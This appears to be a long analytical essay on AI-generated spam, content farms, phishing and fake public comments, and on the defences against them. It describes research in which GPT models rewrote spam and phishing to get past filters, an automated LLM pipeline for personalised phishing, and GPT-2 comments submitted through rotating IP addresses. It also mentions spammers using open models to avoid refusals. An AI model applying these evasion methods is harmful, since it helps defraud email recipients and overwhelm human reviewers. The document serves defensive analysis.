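Google had long banned automatically generated pages meant to manipulate its rankings. In March 2024 it replaced that ban with a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The rule applies whether a person, a program or both wrote the pages. Like the Panda update of 2011, it can therefore catch a farm that employs human writers, and Google doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote the text. Google still has to judge why the pages were published, because a content farm and a plumber may publish equally generic advice written by the same model.

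Google introduced two related rules at the same time. One covers people who buy expired domains to exploit the domains' old reputation, as the new owners of CGS.org may have done. The other covers trusted sites that let outsiders publish pages under the site's name to benefit from its search ranking. Both rules deal with how text is distributed, so they could still work even if nobody could tell AI text from human text.

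When Google announced the changes, it expected them and its earlier work to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April 2024, after completing the update, it put the reduction at 45%. Google was right to measure what searchers see, but it didn't publish the data or explain how it identified low-quality pages.

Outsiders could see only part of the effect. The search marketer Ian Nuttall was tracking about 49,000 sites and found that 837, or 1.7%, had disappeared from Google's index soon after the announcement. Removal is a severe penalty even for a farm whose articles cost almost nothing, because the farm also loses whatever it spent on links and on building up a domain. But the count doesn't measure how quickly the owners started again elsewhere.

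Honest sites lost visitors too. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, reported in May 2024 that its traffic from Google had fallen by 91%. Google had changed its main ranking system and its spam rules at the same time, so the owners couldn't tell which change had hurt them or how to recover. As with Panda, nobody knows how many sites Google demoted by mistake.

Google carried out further spam updates in June and December 2024 and in August 2025, but AI content farms still appeared in its news service. In September 2026 the technology site Futurism exposed Brown Brothers Media, a company that bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI-written articles. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company's sites often held the top places in the "For You" section of Google News, and that most of the company's traffic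 seemed to come from Google. Many of the articles were slight variations on the same story under long, emotional headlines. Some contained plagiarised or invented material, and their supposed experts had fake credentials.

Brown Brothers Media gained distribution by buying *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*, reputable publications that Google's systems seem to have kept treating as reputable after the sale. Futurism saw no lasting action from Google while its reporters were asking about the network. That appeared to change after the story came out, and by 30 September Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. A sanction can therefore stop even a very successful farm, but in this case it took a press investigation.

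### Cutting off the advertising money

Advertisers can reduce content farms' revenue without affecting their search rankings. Software usually auctions each advertising space on a web page as the page loads, and an advertiser can give its buying software a list of sites on which not to bid. NewsGuard sells its list of AI content farms for this purpose, including through The Trade Desk, a large advertising platform.

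Without such lists, well-known companies fund the farms by accident. NewsGuard found advertisements from 141 major brands on AI content farms in two months. One site carried advertisements for Expedia and AT&T beside a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, although Coca-Cola wasn't a sponsor.

NewsGuard sells exclusion lists but has not published any measurement of how much they reduce farms' income. A list of 3,006 sites can't cover the 15,000 that Manach found in French, and an operator can move to a new domain for a few dollars. Exclusion lists also don't affect farms that earn money from links.

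Blocking the account that receives the money could do more damage. All 18 sites with 290,000 posts would have lost their AdSense income if Google had closed one account. But there is little sign that most farms share a weak point like this, as email spammers did with their banks. He and Govindan looked at 2,093 sites with an AdSense account or an affiliate tag, a code that shows who should get the commission on a sale. Only 12% shared an account or tag with another site in the sample. The true figure must be higher, since the sample covered a small part of the web and an owner can use several accounts. Unlike Google, outside researchers can't see who is behind the AdSense accounts.

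Mostly machine-written sites used the advertising network AdSense more often than other sites did (16.9% against 12.1%). They made less use of four advertising companies that tend to be more selective or serve larger publishers, including Raptive and Mediavine (3.7% against 6.3%). They were also much less likely to offer newsletters or ask for subscriptions, which suggests that they depend on people who arrive once from a search and don't return.

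### Is the supply of text what limits bad content?

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Their main argument is that far more false material already existed than anyone could read. Most people in rich democracies see little of it because they get most of their news from mainstream sources. The minority who consume a lot of it do so because it suits their views, and they have never had trouble finding it. If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, adding to the supply changes very little.

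They gave similar answers to two related fears. AI can make a false story more convincing, but people who spread falsehoods already had tools such as photo editors, and often did well with just a real picture and a false caption. AI can also tailor messages to each reader, but the evidence that such targeting persuades people is weak, and the messages still have to reach them.

Some of the evidence since then supports this view. Dolezal and colleagues checked factual claims on websites from 33 months between 2022 and 2025. Months with more AI text didn't have significantly more false statements, although about three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed thought AI was making false information more common. With only 33 months to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect. It did find that the range of ideas narrowed, with AI-written sites 33% more similar to one another in meaning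 than human-written ones.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and the University of Westminster studied 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that people had viewed tens of millions of times (O'Leary, 2026, *What's the harm?*). The study shows that AI fakes can reach many people, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Simon, Altay and Mercier would say that other fakes might have attracted the same viewers. Measuring AI's added effect would require knowing what those people would have seen otherwise.

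A stronger reply is that content farms can attract readers who want accurate information. Someone who searches for how to store eggs wants a correct answer and will probably read whatever the search engine ranks first. If cheap text helps a farm outrank a better page, that reader is worse off.

Cheap text also makes smaller subjects worth covering. At Demand Media's 2010 advertising rates, a 1.7-cent article would pay for itself after two page views, while a $3 article would need about 230. A farm can now publish on thousands of questions that hardly anyone asks, where it may face little competition. The cost of text did limit coverage of these subjects, but that limit has almost disappeared.

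A small amount of text can also be very influential when little else has been written on a subject. Shortly before the midterm elections, Huo investigated a network of sites for the American broadcaster NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

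One person could have written 16 stories by hand in a few weeks, so this success didn't depend on cheap text. The sites did well because they looked like local news and covered races with little other coverage. Google's products did not promote the sites.

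## Email spam since ChatGPT

Email spammers had less to gain from ChatGPT than content farms did, because they could already use one template for a whole mailing. Many of them started using language models anyway. By April 2025, language models generated about half of the spam in one large collection, but spam's share of the world's email was no higher than before ChatGPT.

### How much spam language models write

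*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran et al., 2025) analyzes hundreds of thousands of unwanted emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025.

The researchers couldn't know who or what had written any particular message, so they used dates to check their AI-text detectors. They assumed people had written all the email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they counted any earlier message a detector flagged as a false alarm. The assumption isn't quite right, since OpenAI had already caught customers using GPT-3 for spam, but a few such messages would only have made the detectors look slightly less accurate than they were. The researchers also tested the detectors on emails they had generated themselves, to see how much machine-written text the detectors missed.

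All three detectors showed a steady rise in the machine-written share after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one put that share in April 2025 at about 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as someone such as a chief executive and asks an employee to transfer money.

Hao and colleagues treat both figures as minimums, because a detector that raises few false alarms usually misses some machine-written text. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human-written emails and catches 80% of machine-written ones. If it flags 51% of all spam, about 63% of the spam is machine-written.

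The collection contains only email that Barracuda caught. If fluent writing helps spam get through, the count misses the most successful messages, and language models write an even larger share of all spam. The study also counts messages rather than spammers, so a few very large operations could account for much of the 51%.

Fraudsters who target businesses had less reason to automate their writing, because they send few messages and gain a lot from each success. American victims of business email compromise reported losing an average of $123,000 in 2025, so fraudsters can easily justify spending an hour on the wording. Detectors also do worse on short texts, so they may miss some use of AI in this kind of fraud.

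### Polish and many versions of one message

According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the machine-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but conveyed about the same sense of urgency. Spammers thus seem to have kept their old sales pitches and scams and used the models to improve the English.

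Spammers also used the models to write many versions of the same message. Barracuda thinks they were testing which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks, as marketers do. But spammers have long varied their messages just to avoid matching known spam, so the variation alone doesn't prove they were testing.

Hao told TechRepublic, in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. The evidence for fewer errors is direct, but the evidence for evasion is weaker because Barracuda caught every message in the data.

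### Spam's share of email

Spam made up a smaller share of email in 2025 than in 2022, which suggests that easier text generation had not caused a flood of it. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam. Its earlier annual reports put the share at about 49% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. Estimates for 2009 were above 90%, although companies measure spam in different ways.

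Spam did not outgrow legitimate email, though its volume could have risen without changing its share if legitimate email grew at the same pace. A 49% share means 0.96 spam messages for every legitimate one, and a 45% share means 0.82. For spam to have doubled relative to legitimate email since 2022, its share would have had to reach about 66%.

Email spam has not grown since ChatGPT because text was already a negligible part of the cost of bulk email, and language models don't supply mail servers or addresses.

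Kaspersky's customers encountered over 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted email attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before. One of the company's experts blamed generative AI for making convincing, personalised phishing easy to produce at scale, but the company did not estimate how many of these emails AI had written.

### What victims reported losing

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints from the public about internet crime and, for the first time, separates those that involve AI.

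| Type of complaint in 2025 | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | All losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million (1.0%) |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 (0.4%) | $216 million | $10.3 million (4.8%) |

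These figures undercount complaints involving AI, because the FBI applies the label only when the person complaining mentions AI, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. Victims can rarely tell whether a language model wrote an email. If AI had written 14% of the emails behind business email compromise complaints, the share in Barracuda's data, about 3,500 of those complaints would have involved AI, rather than the 135 labelled. The label also covers cloned voices and faked video, which victims may notice more easily than machine-written text.

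The Consumer Federation of America estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The higher figure for AI-enabled fraud therefore seems to correct for unreported crimes and to add no new information about how often criminals use AI.

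Total losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025. They had grown faster before ChatGPT, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022. Much of the money had little to do with email. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the largest source of losses in 2025 at $7.2 billion, typically starts with a text message, an advertisement, or a contact on social media or a dating app. So the losses don't show a clear effect of AI-written email, but they are too crude a measure to rule one out.

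### Rewriting spam to get past SpamAssassin

Several groups have tested whether a language model can reword spam to get it past filters. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) tested SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, on spam reworded by GPT-3.5. They asked the model to make the spam less aggressive and replace spam-like words while keeping all the links, which cost 0.17 cents per email.

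In the study's best-known result, SpamAssassin let through 73.7% of the rewritten emails. It let through at most 0.4% when the researchers instead swapped spam-like words for milder ones from a list, much as an article spinner would.

The 73.7% comes from only 137 emails, and the researchers had removed most of their technical headers so that the filter had to judge the text. Even before any rewriting, SpamAssassin passed 91% of the spam without its headers. Josten and Weis rewrote only emails from the small remainder that it had caught. When they kept the original headers, the rewritten emails got through much less often:

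| Version of the emails | Spam passed before any change | Caught spam that passed after word replacement | Caught spam that passed after rewriting by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original headers | 38.3% | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| Most headers removed | 91.0% | 0% | 73.7% |

Rewriting clearly worked better than replacing words. But Josten and Weis ran SpamAssassin with its default settings on spam almost 20 years old, and they acknowledged that the emails' age and the choice of filter might explain part of the result.

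A large email provider also has information that this test left out and that rewriting the body of a message doesn't change. It can see whether a server has sent spam before, whether the sender's domain is new, whether thousands of other customers have received the same link, and how many of them have reported it.

GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite between a fifth and a quarter of the emails, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. A spammer could avoid these refusals by running an open model.

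### Tests on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on Gmail accounts and on two filters, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, which is sold to organisations. They had GPT-4o rewrite 600 old phishing emails with two prompts. In the first, they told it to avoid urgency, deadlines, sums of money and impersonal greetings. In the second, they added three examples of phishing emails that they had rewritten to get past filters.

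| Filter | Original emails missed | Missed after rewriting with instructions | Missed after rewriting with examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% |
| Proofpoint | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% |

All three filters did worse on the rewritten emails, though they still caught most of them. On a second set of 400 emails, mostly offers of large sums of money, Gmail missed 1% of the originals and 12 to 13% of the rewritten versions. Some of the decline may be because the originals were unusually easy to catch. They belong to a public research collection, so the filters may have processed the same text before.

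Afane and colleagues also trained three simple classifiers on rewritten phishing emails. This raised their accuracy on new rewritten emails by 10 to 13%, and the best reached 94.4%. Filters in 2004 had also recovered after retraining on spam padded with innocent words, but in both cases the senders had no chance to respond.

Gmail did much worse in a test by Teesside University researchers, letting through 86% of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4. Outlook let through 96%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also blocked 58 to 66% of the legitimate machine-written emails, so it may have been reacting to the sender or the style rather than the fraud.

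The two results for Gmail are hard to reconcile. Such experiments also resemble small, targeted attacks more than bulk spam, because researchers send a few dozen or a few hundred messages, while a spammer sends millions. When a new sender writes to only a handful of test accounts, the provider has no complaints to act on and little history to check.

### An experiment on 7,700 university employees

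*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people clicked on links in different kinds of phishing email. The researchers sent one message each to almost all of the 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular anti-phishing training. The university exempted the messages from its spam filter, so the results reflect only what recipients did.

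The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. For most of these, open language models running on the researchers' own computer then wrote a personal email in four steps:

1. One model read the first five search results and extracted what they said about the person.
2. Another turned this into a short profile.
3. A third picked a suitable sender from a list of invented people, such as a conference organiser.
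4. A version of the same model, with extra training on invented examples, wrote the email.

The whole process took about 50 hours on one graphics card. Including the search fees, it cost around $120, or 3 cents per email.

For comparison, a senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote personalized emails to 100 employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The remaining employees got one of two generic emails, either a fake password warning written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

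| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by language models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4%.)

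The two generic emails show no benefit from machine writing. The difference between them could be due to chance, and a benefit of more than about one percentage point is unlikely. But the comparison covers only two messages, which differed in subject as well as author.

### Fluency and personalisation

On the headline figures, personalisation by language models raised the click rate from 3.9%, the average for the two generic emails, to 10.0%. That overstates the effect, because the groups contained different people. Everyone who got a personalised email had information about them online, while most of those who got a generic email had none. The researchers had, however, also sent generic emails to about 600 people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

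| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by language models | Generic, written by GPT-4o | Generic, written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None found | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, personalised emails drew about one and a half times as many clicks as GPT-4o's generic email and about twice as many as the human-written one. The generic figures in the first three rows are rough because each covers only about 100 people, so a single click changes it by about a percentage point. Personalisation still seems to help, but by less than the nearly threefold increase that Czybik and colleagues emphasise.

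Personalizing the emails made almost no difference for the people with the most information online. The researchers suggest that the models, given more material, paraphrased it and kept fewer of the details that make an email seem personal, but the measured differences in the text were small. Well-known academics may instead have learned to ignore unexpected invitations because they get so many.

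A human expert did much better than the models, with 24 clicks from 99 emails. With so few recipients, the true rate could be from about 16 to 33%, but even the low end is above the models' rate. The expert spent seven minutes per email, which would cost $3.50 at $30 an hour, more than a hundred times the models' cost per email.

Even at 3 cents a message, personalising bulk spam is expensive. Around 2010, sending an email cost about a tenth of a cent at Freelancer.com prices, so personalising it would have cost thirty times as much. Personalising the almost 350 million pharmacy messages that researchers tracked in the Storm botnet would have cost about $10.5 million, and those messages led to only 28 attempted purchases. Personalisation is profitable only when a victim is worth far more than a pill buyer, for example when a stolen password gives access to a company's network. The main new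 risk in email is therefore targeted fraud on a larger scale, which spam counts detect poorly.

### Studies with different results

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Heiding and colleagues (2026) found that fully automated phishing emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same rate as emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person helped the model, and 12% for generic phishing emails.

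That study had only 101 participants, divided into four groups, according to The Debrief. With about 25 people per group, a measured rate of 54% could mean a true rate of roughly 35% to 73%. Heiding and colleagues also used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Czybik and colleagues used small open models because the university's privacy rules and their scenario of a secretive attacker ruled out online services. In a small informal trial, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable than those in either study, so the human advantage has probably shrunk or disappeared.

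The very high rates in Heiding's experiment also can't be applied to ordinary workplaces. The German university's staff had regular training against phishing and had received a warning a week before the emails began, which probably lowered their click rates. Czybik and colleagues review a much larger study of 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes, in which machine-written emails sometimes drew click rates above 30%, mainly at smaller companies. Click rates depend heavily on the recipients and the pretext, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

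The evidence on fluency alone is more consistent. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany et al., 2024) tested emails that appeared to come from inside the recipient's own organisation on 9,129 people at a university. The machine-written emails did about as well as the human-written ones. Some other researchers have found that machine-written emails do better than standard templates. A fraudster who writes poor English probably gains more from a language model than one who already has a good template, but these experiments compared the models with competent writers.

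### Gmail's and Yahoo's rules for senders

In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo introduced requirements that ignore the wording of messages. The strictest apply to bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to their users, according to Ville de Montréal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*. These senders have to set up three kinds of authentication:

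- SPF is a public list of the servers that may send email for a domain.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that the domain's owner approved the message and that nobody has altered it on the way.
- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner say what should happen to messages that fail.

These checks require a message that claims to come from a bank to be sent from a server, or carry a signature, that the bank has authorised. Without them, a spammer can put any address in the "From" line.

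Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click. Google won't help them with delivery problems if users report more than 0.3% of their messages as spam. Google planned to start rejecting some messages in April 2024 and to enforce the remaining rules from June at the earliest, according to its timetable as quoted in Sophos' *Understanding Gmail and Yahoo DMARC requirements*. Gmail began permanently rejecting messages from repeat offenders in November 2025, according to DMARCguard's *Gmail & Yahoo Bulk-Sender Readiness*.

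Many senders complied quickly. Warren's *One month of Google and Yahoo's new requirements for bulk senders* (2024) reports that more than 91% of the world's domains had no DMARC record before the rules took effect. A month later, there were nearly 800,000 more records. AutoSPF's *Google Yahoo bulk sender mandate changes over two years* reports that 50% more bulk senders were following recommended security practices in 2024, and that the number of unauthenticated messages fell by 33 for every person on Earth.

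These numbers mostly reflect legitimate companies updating their systems. The number of scams that reached people is a better measure of the effect on abuse. Gmail users encountered 35% fewer scams in the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, according to Google figures that AutoSPF repeats, even though the machine-written share of spam in Barracuda's data was rising during the same period.

Google hasn't shown that the new rules caused the decline. It changes its filters all the time, there was no comparison group, and the company was reporting on its own product. The companies that publish adoption figures also sell authentication services, so they benefit from presenting the rules as a success.

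Authentication proves which domain sent a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. A fraudster can buy a domain that looks like a company's real one and authenticate it correctly. The rules then help only by tying complaints to that domain, so the fraudster has to keep replacing it. Someone who sends a few dozen personalised emails may never attract enough complaints to need a new domain.

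Spammers can also send messages from a trusted company's addresses. In 2025, Kaspersky found that they were creating organisations on OpenAI's website and using its team invitation feature to send spam from genuine OpenAI addresses.

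## Journals, public consultations and other queues read by people

An email provider can discard a million spam messages without anyone reading them, but a journal asks reviewers to read each paper, and an American government agency has to consider every relevant comment on a rule it proposes. Journals and agencies could keep up partly because a passable text took effort to write, so few people sent one without a serious reason.

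The profit formula for spam leaves out the reader's time, which is the main loss in queues read by people. If a paper takes two weeks to write and three hours to review, no single author can overwhelm the reviewers. But one person with software that writes a paper in a second can use up the time of every reviewer in the field.

### Computer science papers from a grammar

SCIgen is a free program that writes fake computer science papers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created it in 2005 to show that a paper didn't need to make sense to get into a conference, and "to maximize amusement", according to Hot Air's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish scientific papers* (2014).

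The program follows a grammar, which is a set of rules for filling templates. Each template contains slots, and the text that fills a slot can contain further slots. Here is a tiny invented grammar of this kind:

| Slot | What can fill it |
|---|---|
| SENTENCE | We VERB that THINGS and THINGS are RELATION. |
| VERB | argue, confirm, demonstrate |
| THINGS | ADJECTIVE NOUN |
| ADJECTIVE | wireless, scalable, probabilistic |
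| NOUN | compilers, hash tables, archetypes |
| RELATION | largely incompatible, entirely unrelated |

One possible result is "We confirm that wireless compilers and probabilistic archetypes are largely incompatible." These few rules can produce 486 sentences, and SCIgen has enough rules to generate a whole paper with figures and references. Unlike the sentences in Markov text, SCIgen's are all grammatical, because a person wrote the templates. But each sentence's meaning is unconnected to the next, so a computer scientist who read a page would know it was nonsense.

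Some conferences evidently accepted papers that nobody had read. In 2012 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé found papers generated by the program SCIgen in the proceedings of more than 30 conferences, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Publishers withdrew more than 120 of these papers in 2014. A year later Labbé released SciDetect, a free program that recognises SCIgen's stock phrases and structures.

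*Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021) identified 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers through a systematic search. About one in six of the papers its detector flagged was a false alarm. The medical magazine Proto (2022) credits SciDetect with hundreds of retractions, but publishers had formally retracted only 12 of these 243 papers and quietly removed another 34.

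Cabanac and Labbé estimate that SCIgen generated only about four in every million scientific papers. It had been free for anyone to use for 16 years, so the cost of generating text can't have kept the number down. Authors still had to find a conference or journal that would accept nonsense, and many of these charge fees. The search covered only one type of generator, so it is weak evidence of how many fake papers existed in all.

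Cabanac and Labbé found that some fraudsters had edited the reference lists of nonsense papers to cite genuine work, apparently to raise someone's citation count. Universities use citation counts to judge researchers, and a citation, like a spam link, can count even if nobody reads the text around it.

### Tortured phrases

Fraudsters also filled papers using article spinners, which reworded real articles to get them past plagiarism checkers. But the spinners reworded technical terms too, which have no synonyms. Cabanac, Labbé and Alexander Magazinov called the results "tortured phrases" in their 2021 study of that name. One example is "irregular esteem" for "random value".

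A spun paper makes more sense than a SCIgen paper because a person wrote the original, but a specialist should still notice the odd terms. *Nature* reported in August 2021 that the three researchers had found more than 860 publications containing at least one of the phrases they searched for. The reviewers of these papers either hadn't read them closely or hadn't cared.

The researchers used the phrases to build a detector, the Problematic Paper Screener. Volunteers list tortured phrases from different fields, and the software searches the scientific literature for them every night, according to CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research agency. Proto reports that this found many more papers than the search for SCIgen text had, including some written only partly by software.

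A tortured phrase doesn't prove that a study was invented. A researcher with weak English may have used a spinner to reword a genuine paper, so someone has to examine each case. Screening for these phrases also works only if the rewording software picks bad synonyms. A language model asked to reword the same article will normally keep "random value", and then nothing will match the screener's list.

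### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, asked the public about its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021).

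| Who submitted the comments | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hired for a broadband industry campaign | more than 8.5 million | for repeal |
| A 19-year-old student in California | more than 7.7 million | against repeal |
| A group that investigators could not identify | more than 1.6 million | against repeal |

The spam in the FCC's net neutrality consultation was crude. By the middle of May, someone had filed the same comment 440,000 times, according to Pressman (2017), in *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules*. Other campaigns used the same method as article spinners. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes a sentence from a campaign of 1.3 million comments that had eight parts with three alternatives for each, which gives 3⁸ or 6,561 versions. One company generated over a million comments with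 a text generation program, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*.

Identical wording didn't show that a comment was fake, because campaign groups often write a letter and ask supporters to send it under their own names, which is legitimate. The 440,000 copies of that comment sent to the FCC were fraudulent because they were submitted under people's names without their agreement.

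The industry group Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for its 8.5 million comments. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), it hired six "lead generators", companies that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to recruit commenters by offering prizes such as gift cards, but instead they submitted comments in the names of real people who hadn't agreed.

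Some of the work passed through a chain of subcontractors. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes an advertising firm at the end of one chain that claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names from hacked records posted online in 2016, and took most of the rest from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC consultation. The student who opposed repeal invented names and email addresses and used software to submit the comments.

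Broadband for America paid about 49 cents a comment, slightly more than the 44 cents Musser estimated a propagandist would pay a person to write a short post. But hardly anyone wrote anything, and the money was meant to pay for finding willing people. The lead generators avoided that expense by faking people's consent, so a better text generator would have saved them almost nothing.

The text-based analyses that followed were good at finding duplicates but could mislead about who was behind them. Weiss, citing early analyses, counts about 17 million comments for repeal and 5 million against. The 5 million figure must be too low if the Attorney General correctly found more than 9 million fake comments against repeal. Weiss also cites an estimate that at most 800,000 comments were unique and authentic, and that over 99% of these opposed repeal. The 99% figure may be roughly right for people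 who wrote their own comments, but it leaves out everyone who honestly signed a form letter.

The FCC voted three to two for repeal that December. According to internal documents, the industry wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". But he had proposed the repeal himself, and consultations aren't votes, so there is little reason to think the fake comments changed the outcome. They did make it much harder to find out what the public thought.

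Three of the lead generators, responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay $4.4 million. Three more later paid $615,000, according to the New York State Office of the Attorney General's *New York Attorney General James Secures $615,000 from Companies*. The six together paid more than the whole campaign had cost. The broadband companies that had funded it paid no penalty, because investigators found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud.

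### A thousand comments from GPT-2

Two years later, Max Weiss tested whether a neural text generator could do the same thing without leaving duplicates. He chose a federal consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The plan would have required some recipients to report that they were working.

Weiss started with 18,896 comments that people had sent to similar consultations about 17 other states. He replaced the names of the states, cities and governors with Idaho's, then fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on the edited comments. The model wrote 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 (48%) that seemed most coherent and relevant. That share is well above the 25% at which, by Musser's calculation, a language model becomes cheaper than human writers.

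A program on an old laptop then pasted each comment into the consultation's web page, submitted it and waited a random time before the next. It submitted all 1,001 comments in just over four days, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 the consultation received. The website began refusing connections from Weiss's IP address after 897 comments, so the program sent the other 104 through 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and was not blocked again. Weiss had marked each comment with a hidden code and withdrew them all when the consultation closed.

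He recruited 198 people on Mechanical Turk to test whether readers could tell the difference. They first had to classify at least five of six easy examples correctly, and 90 failed, although some of them may have been clicking at random. The other 108 each judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 by GPT-2 and 50 that other people had submitted. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

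These readers saw only short comments from the half of GPT-2's output that Weiss had judged good enough. Civil servants who knew the subject might have done better. But an agency can't reject a comment just for being clumsy, since many real ones are. Some of GPT-2's comments raised points an agency would have to take seriously, such as the cost of checking whether recipients worked. Others described invented experiences, including 35 years as a social worker in Idaho.

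An agency can read one copy of a form letter and count the rest, but it has to read a thousand different comments one by one. At two minutes each, Weiss's thousand comments would have taken about 33 hours to read. Ignoring them would have been risky, because courts had already blocked similar plans in three states where officials hadn't properly considered the objections. Weiss could have sent far more, since GPT-2 had written over 200 comments for every one that came from someone else.

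Nobody seems to have actually done this on a scale close to that of 2017, but some cases may have gone undetected because agencies had no reliable way to recognise such comments.

### Checking who is commenting

Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs. Human solvers charged a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA around 2010. At that price, CAPTCHAs would have added a dollar to the cost of Weiss's experiment and about $8,500 to an industry campaign that cost $4.2 million. They might have deterred the student, who would have had to pay $7,700.

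Checking identities would be a stronger defence, since both sides in 2017 relied on false names, but it would discourage honest people who lack the right documents or fear giving their names to the government. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, recommends verifying that commenters are human, with attention to privacy and accessibility. It also wants agencies to hold more public hearings and to survey people who use their services. A survey avoids fake volunteers because the agency chooses whom to ask, but it is much better at measuring opinion than at finding the one person who has noticed a flaw in the rule.

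### Science fiction stories and self-published books

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, accepts stories from anyone and paid 12 cents a word in early 2023, or $480 for a 4,000-word story. Its editor, Neil Clarke, used to ban about ten people a month, mostly for plagiarism. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he banned about 100, and by 20 February he had banned more than 500 that month. By then about two-fifths of the stories the magazine was receiving were machine-written, and Clarke closed it to submissions.

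The stories were bad, and Clarke said he could recognise them easily, but he still had to open each one. If an editor needs two minutes to reject a story, 500 take about 17 hours, and the magazine had a small staff. Many of the senders weren't science fiction writers. Clarke blamed the submissions on videos and websites that promoted ChatGPT as a way to make easy money.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of selling a story for $480 is worth 48 cents, which is too little to justify a week of writing but enough to justify a minute with a chatbot. These stories actually had almost no chance of selling, so the senders were wasting their own time too, but they didn't know that. Each sender tried only briefly and new ones kept arriving, so the magazine couldn't rely on them to learn.

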